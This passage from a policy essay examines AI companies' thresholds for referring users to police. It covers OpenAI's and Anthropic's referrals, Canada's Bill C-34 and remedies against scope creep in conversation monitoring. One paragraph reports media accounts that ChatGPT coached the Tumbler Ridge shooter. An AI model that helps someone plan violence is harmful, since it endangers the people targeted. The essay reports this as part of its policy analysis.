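| April 2026 | A threat can qualify even if the user has not stated a target, means or timing |
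| October 2026 | It made more than 200 referrals between July and September |

OpenAI was already scanning for violence in June 2025, the month it published its policy on biology. That month it flagged the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and staff considered calling the police. The company therefore already had a threshold for violent threats and did not extend a system built for pathogens to cover gunmen, although the order of its announcements suggests otherwise.

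The 2026 change is better evidence of expansion. OpenAI called its criteria "flexible" in April, though it still requires a credible and imminent risk. The kind of harm stayed the same, but reviewers can now infer a plan that the user hasn't spelled out. The change catches more real plotters, but also more people who are only venting.

Referrals seem to have risen steeply. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 a year, while 200 in three months is a rate of 800 a year, at least 26 times as many. The two figures may cover different things. OpenAI gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and no baseline, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the new standard is an improvement without knowing how many of the 200 people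 were dangerous.

In its October post, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The company was working on stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. These measures restrict historians and curious teenagers, but they are less intrusive than lowering the bar for referral because they don't require an employee to read anything.

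Anthropic's record is too short to show a trend. Its San Francisco and Florida referrals both concerned threats to shoot people. Nobody has reported a case in which Anthropic used its wider terms to refer someone over property or fraud.

### Canada's proposals for compulsory reporting

The strongest pressure to extend referral has come from Canadian politicians. Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" disclose personal information when they see a risk of significant harm, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report people planning violence.

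In 2021, the federal government considered a duty to report to the police, but it dropped the idea after strong objections. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press, in an article carried by CKOM, that companies should report serious concerns even when the danger isn't imminent. But she said that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", because the police could not handle the volume and many of the people reported would have done nothing wrong. She also thought a legal threshold might not differ much from OpenAI's existing one.

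One expert quoted by Q107 suggested copying a Californian law that makes large AI companies report potentially catastrophic uses to the state. That law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 25, so the attack that led Canadians to demand a reporting duty fell below the Californian threshold. A duty that covered such attacks would have to extend to harms smaller than catastrophes.

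Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, wanted Canada to regulate chatbots at once, but warned that starting with reporting would raise constitutional and privacy problems and neglect how companies design their products. The Consumer Choice Center's *Tumbler Ridge tragedy demands policy change, not sweeping new government powers* warned that a low threshold for reporting would lead companies to monitor and report too much.

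The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It contains no duty to report users to the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people (Government of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*). Chatbot companies would also have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police, with statistics on the notifications they make (Osler, *Bill C-34 at a glance*, 2026). A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*).

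British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill promising but said it fell short of the reporting threshold the province had requested (Government of British Columbia, 2026). Other critics think it goes too far. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police.

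The incentive critics describe is real, since it resembles the one that leads banks to over-report. But the bill would fine companies for breaking its rules, and those rules don't require them to call the police. The bill would affect scanning more. The government says companies need not monitor proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless some software recognises that intention. The model itself could recognise it without showing the text to anyone.

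Two features of the bill leave room for expansion. It exempts private messages between people to protect their privacy, but it covers conversations with a chatbot, which are at least as private. It also lets the regulator make regulations requiring further measures when a user expresses an intention to harm someone. Those measures seem to include telling the police, so the regulator might be able to impose a reporting duty without another vote in Parliament. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations.

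Pressure for stronger rules returned in September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing party has a majority, so a reporting duty will pass only if ministers want it. Debate in committee has mostly been about an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech.

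### Creep or a separate case

This record can be read as showing several of Volokh's mechanisms at work. OpenAI already had the software and reviewers, so it could lower the threshold at little extra cost. A terrible case then made the old threshold look indefensible, and politicians asked for more. On this reading, the next shocking case, perhaps a kidnapping or a suicide, will lead OpenAI to lower the threshold again.

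The other reading is that violence is a different harm with its own justification. Threats to shoot people are far more common than plots to start an epidemic, and easier for a reviewer to recognise. The police can also act on them by visiting a house or removing a gun. A company could reject the argument about pandemics and still have good reason to report a man who names his victim and says when he will kill her.

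The second reading fits OpenAI's record better so far. The company never promised to look only for catastrophes, so it has broken no promise like Singapore's, and the publicly known referrals involve threats to life. But reading conversations about guns and searching them for hackers each need their own justification. If OpenAI began referring people over theft or drugs using a system it had defended by citing epidemics, that would be creep, even if its terms of service had always allowed it.

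### Which remedies would work

Volokh points out that people may block a useful first step only because they expect it to lead to a bad second one, a problem he calls the slippery slope inefficiency. He argues that firm limits on power can make modest measures easier to adopt, since people can then support them with less worry about the next step. A company that wants users to accept a narrow scan therefore has a reason to commit to such limits, though whether a given limit helps depends on how the power would otherwise spread.

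| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | What experience suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | People accept a rule because it already exists | Mixed: legislators often renew |
| Published counts | Small changes go unnoticed | Weak unless someone can act on them |
| Access logs | None of those described above | Useful against snooping by individuals |
| Outside audit of what the software looks for | Adding a category is cheap and invisible | Little experience with AI companies |
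| Penalties for misuse | The next use costs little | Strong when the law covers the police too |

Expiry dates force supporters of a power to argue for it again, but they may find that easy. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to lapse at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. An expiry date worked better in 2015, when the law behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records ran out. By then an official board had found that the programme had achieved very little, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one. An expiry date on a pathogen scan would also work better if outside experts, rather than the company, judged whether the scan had achieved anything.

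Delayed-notice warrants kept spreading even though annual reports to Congress recorded their growth. In Britain, by contrast, counts of council surveillance gave campaigners evidence, and Parliament changed the law. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To show whether review is spreading to lesser harms, the report would have to give the number of conversations flagged, read and referred for each kind of harm, rather than a single total. Readers could then see if fraud cases began to outnumber weapons cases. The Canadian bill is more demanding than OpenAI's post because a company would have to provide its criteria along with the statistics.

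Companies most readily mention access logs as a remedy, and Anthropic promises them to some business customers. Logs would expose an employee who looked up a former girlfriend, but they would not flag a management decision to search for drug dealing, because every reviewer who opened those conversations would have permission. An auditor who can compare the list of categories with last year's would notice the new category. The auditor also needs the right to publish what changed, or the company can accept the criticism in private and carry on.

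Penalties most directly affect whether powers spread to lesser harms, and they can discourage or encourage that spread. Australia punished officials who used contact-tracing data for other purposes, and police did not obtain the data. American regulators punish banks that report too little, and banks send millions of reports. If Canada or another country makes AI companies report threats, it could reduce the risk of excessive reporting by fining them for reckless reports as well as serious failures to report, and by not penalizing honest mistakes of either kind.

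A company can't bind the police by itself, but it can make its own promise expensive to break. It could promise in its terms of service to use flagged conversations only to prevent deaths and meet its legal duties, and to pay a fixed sum to any user whose text it uses for anything else. Changing those terms would then require a public announcement, and the company could agree to apply the new version only to conversations that began after the announcement.
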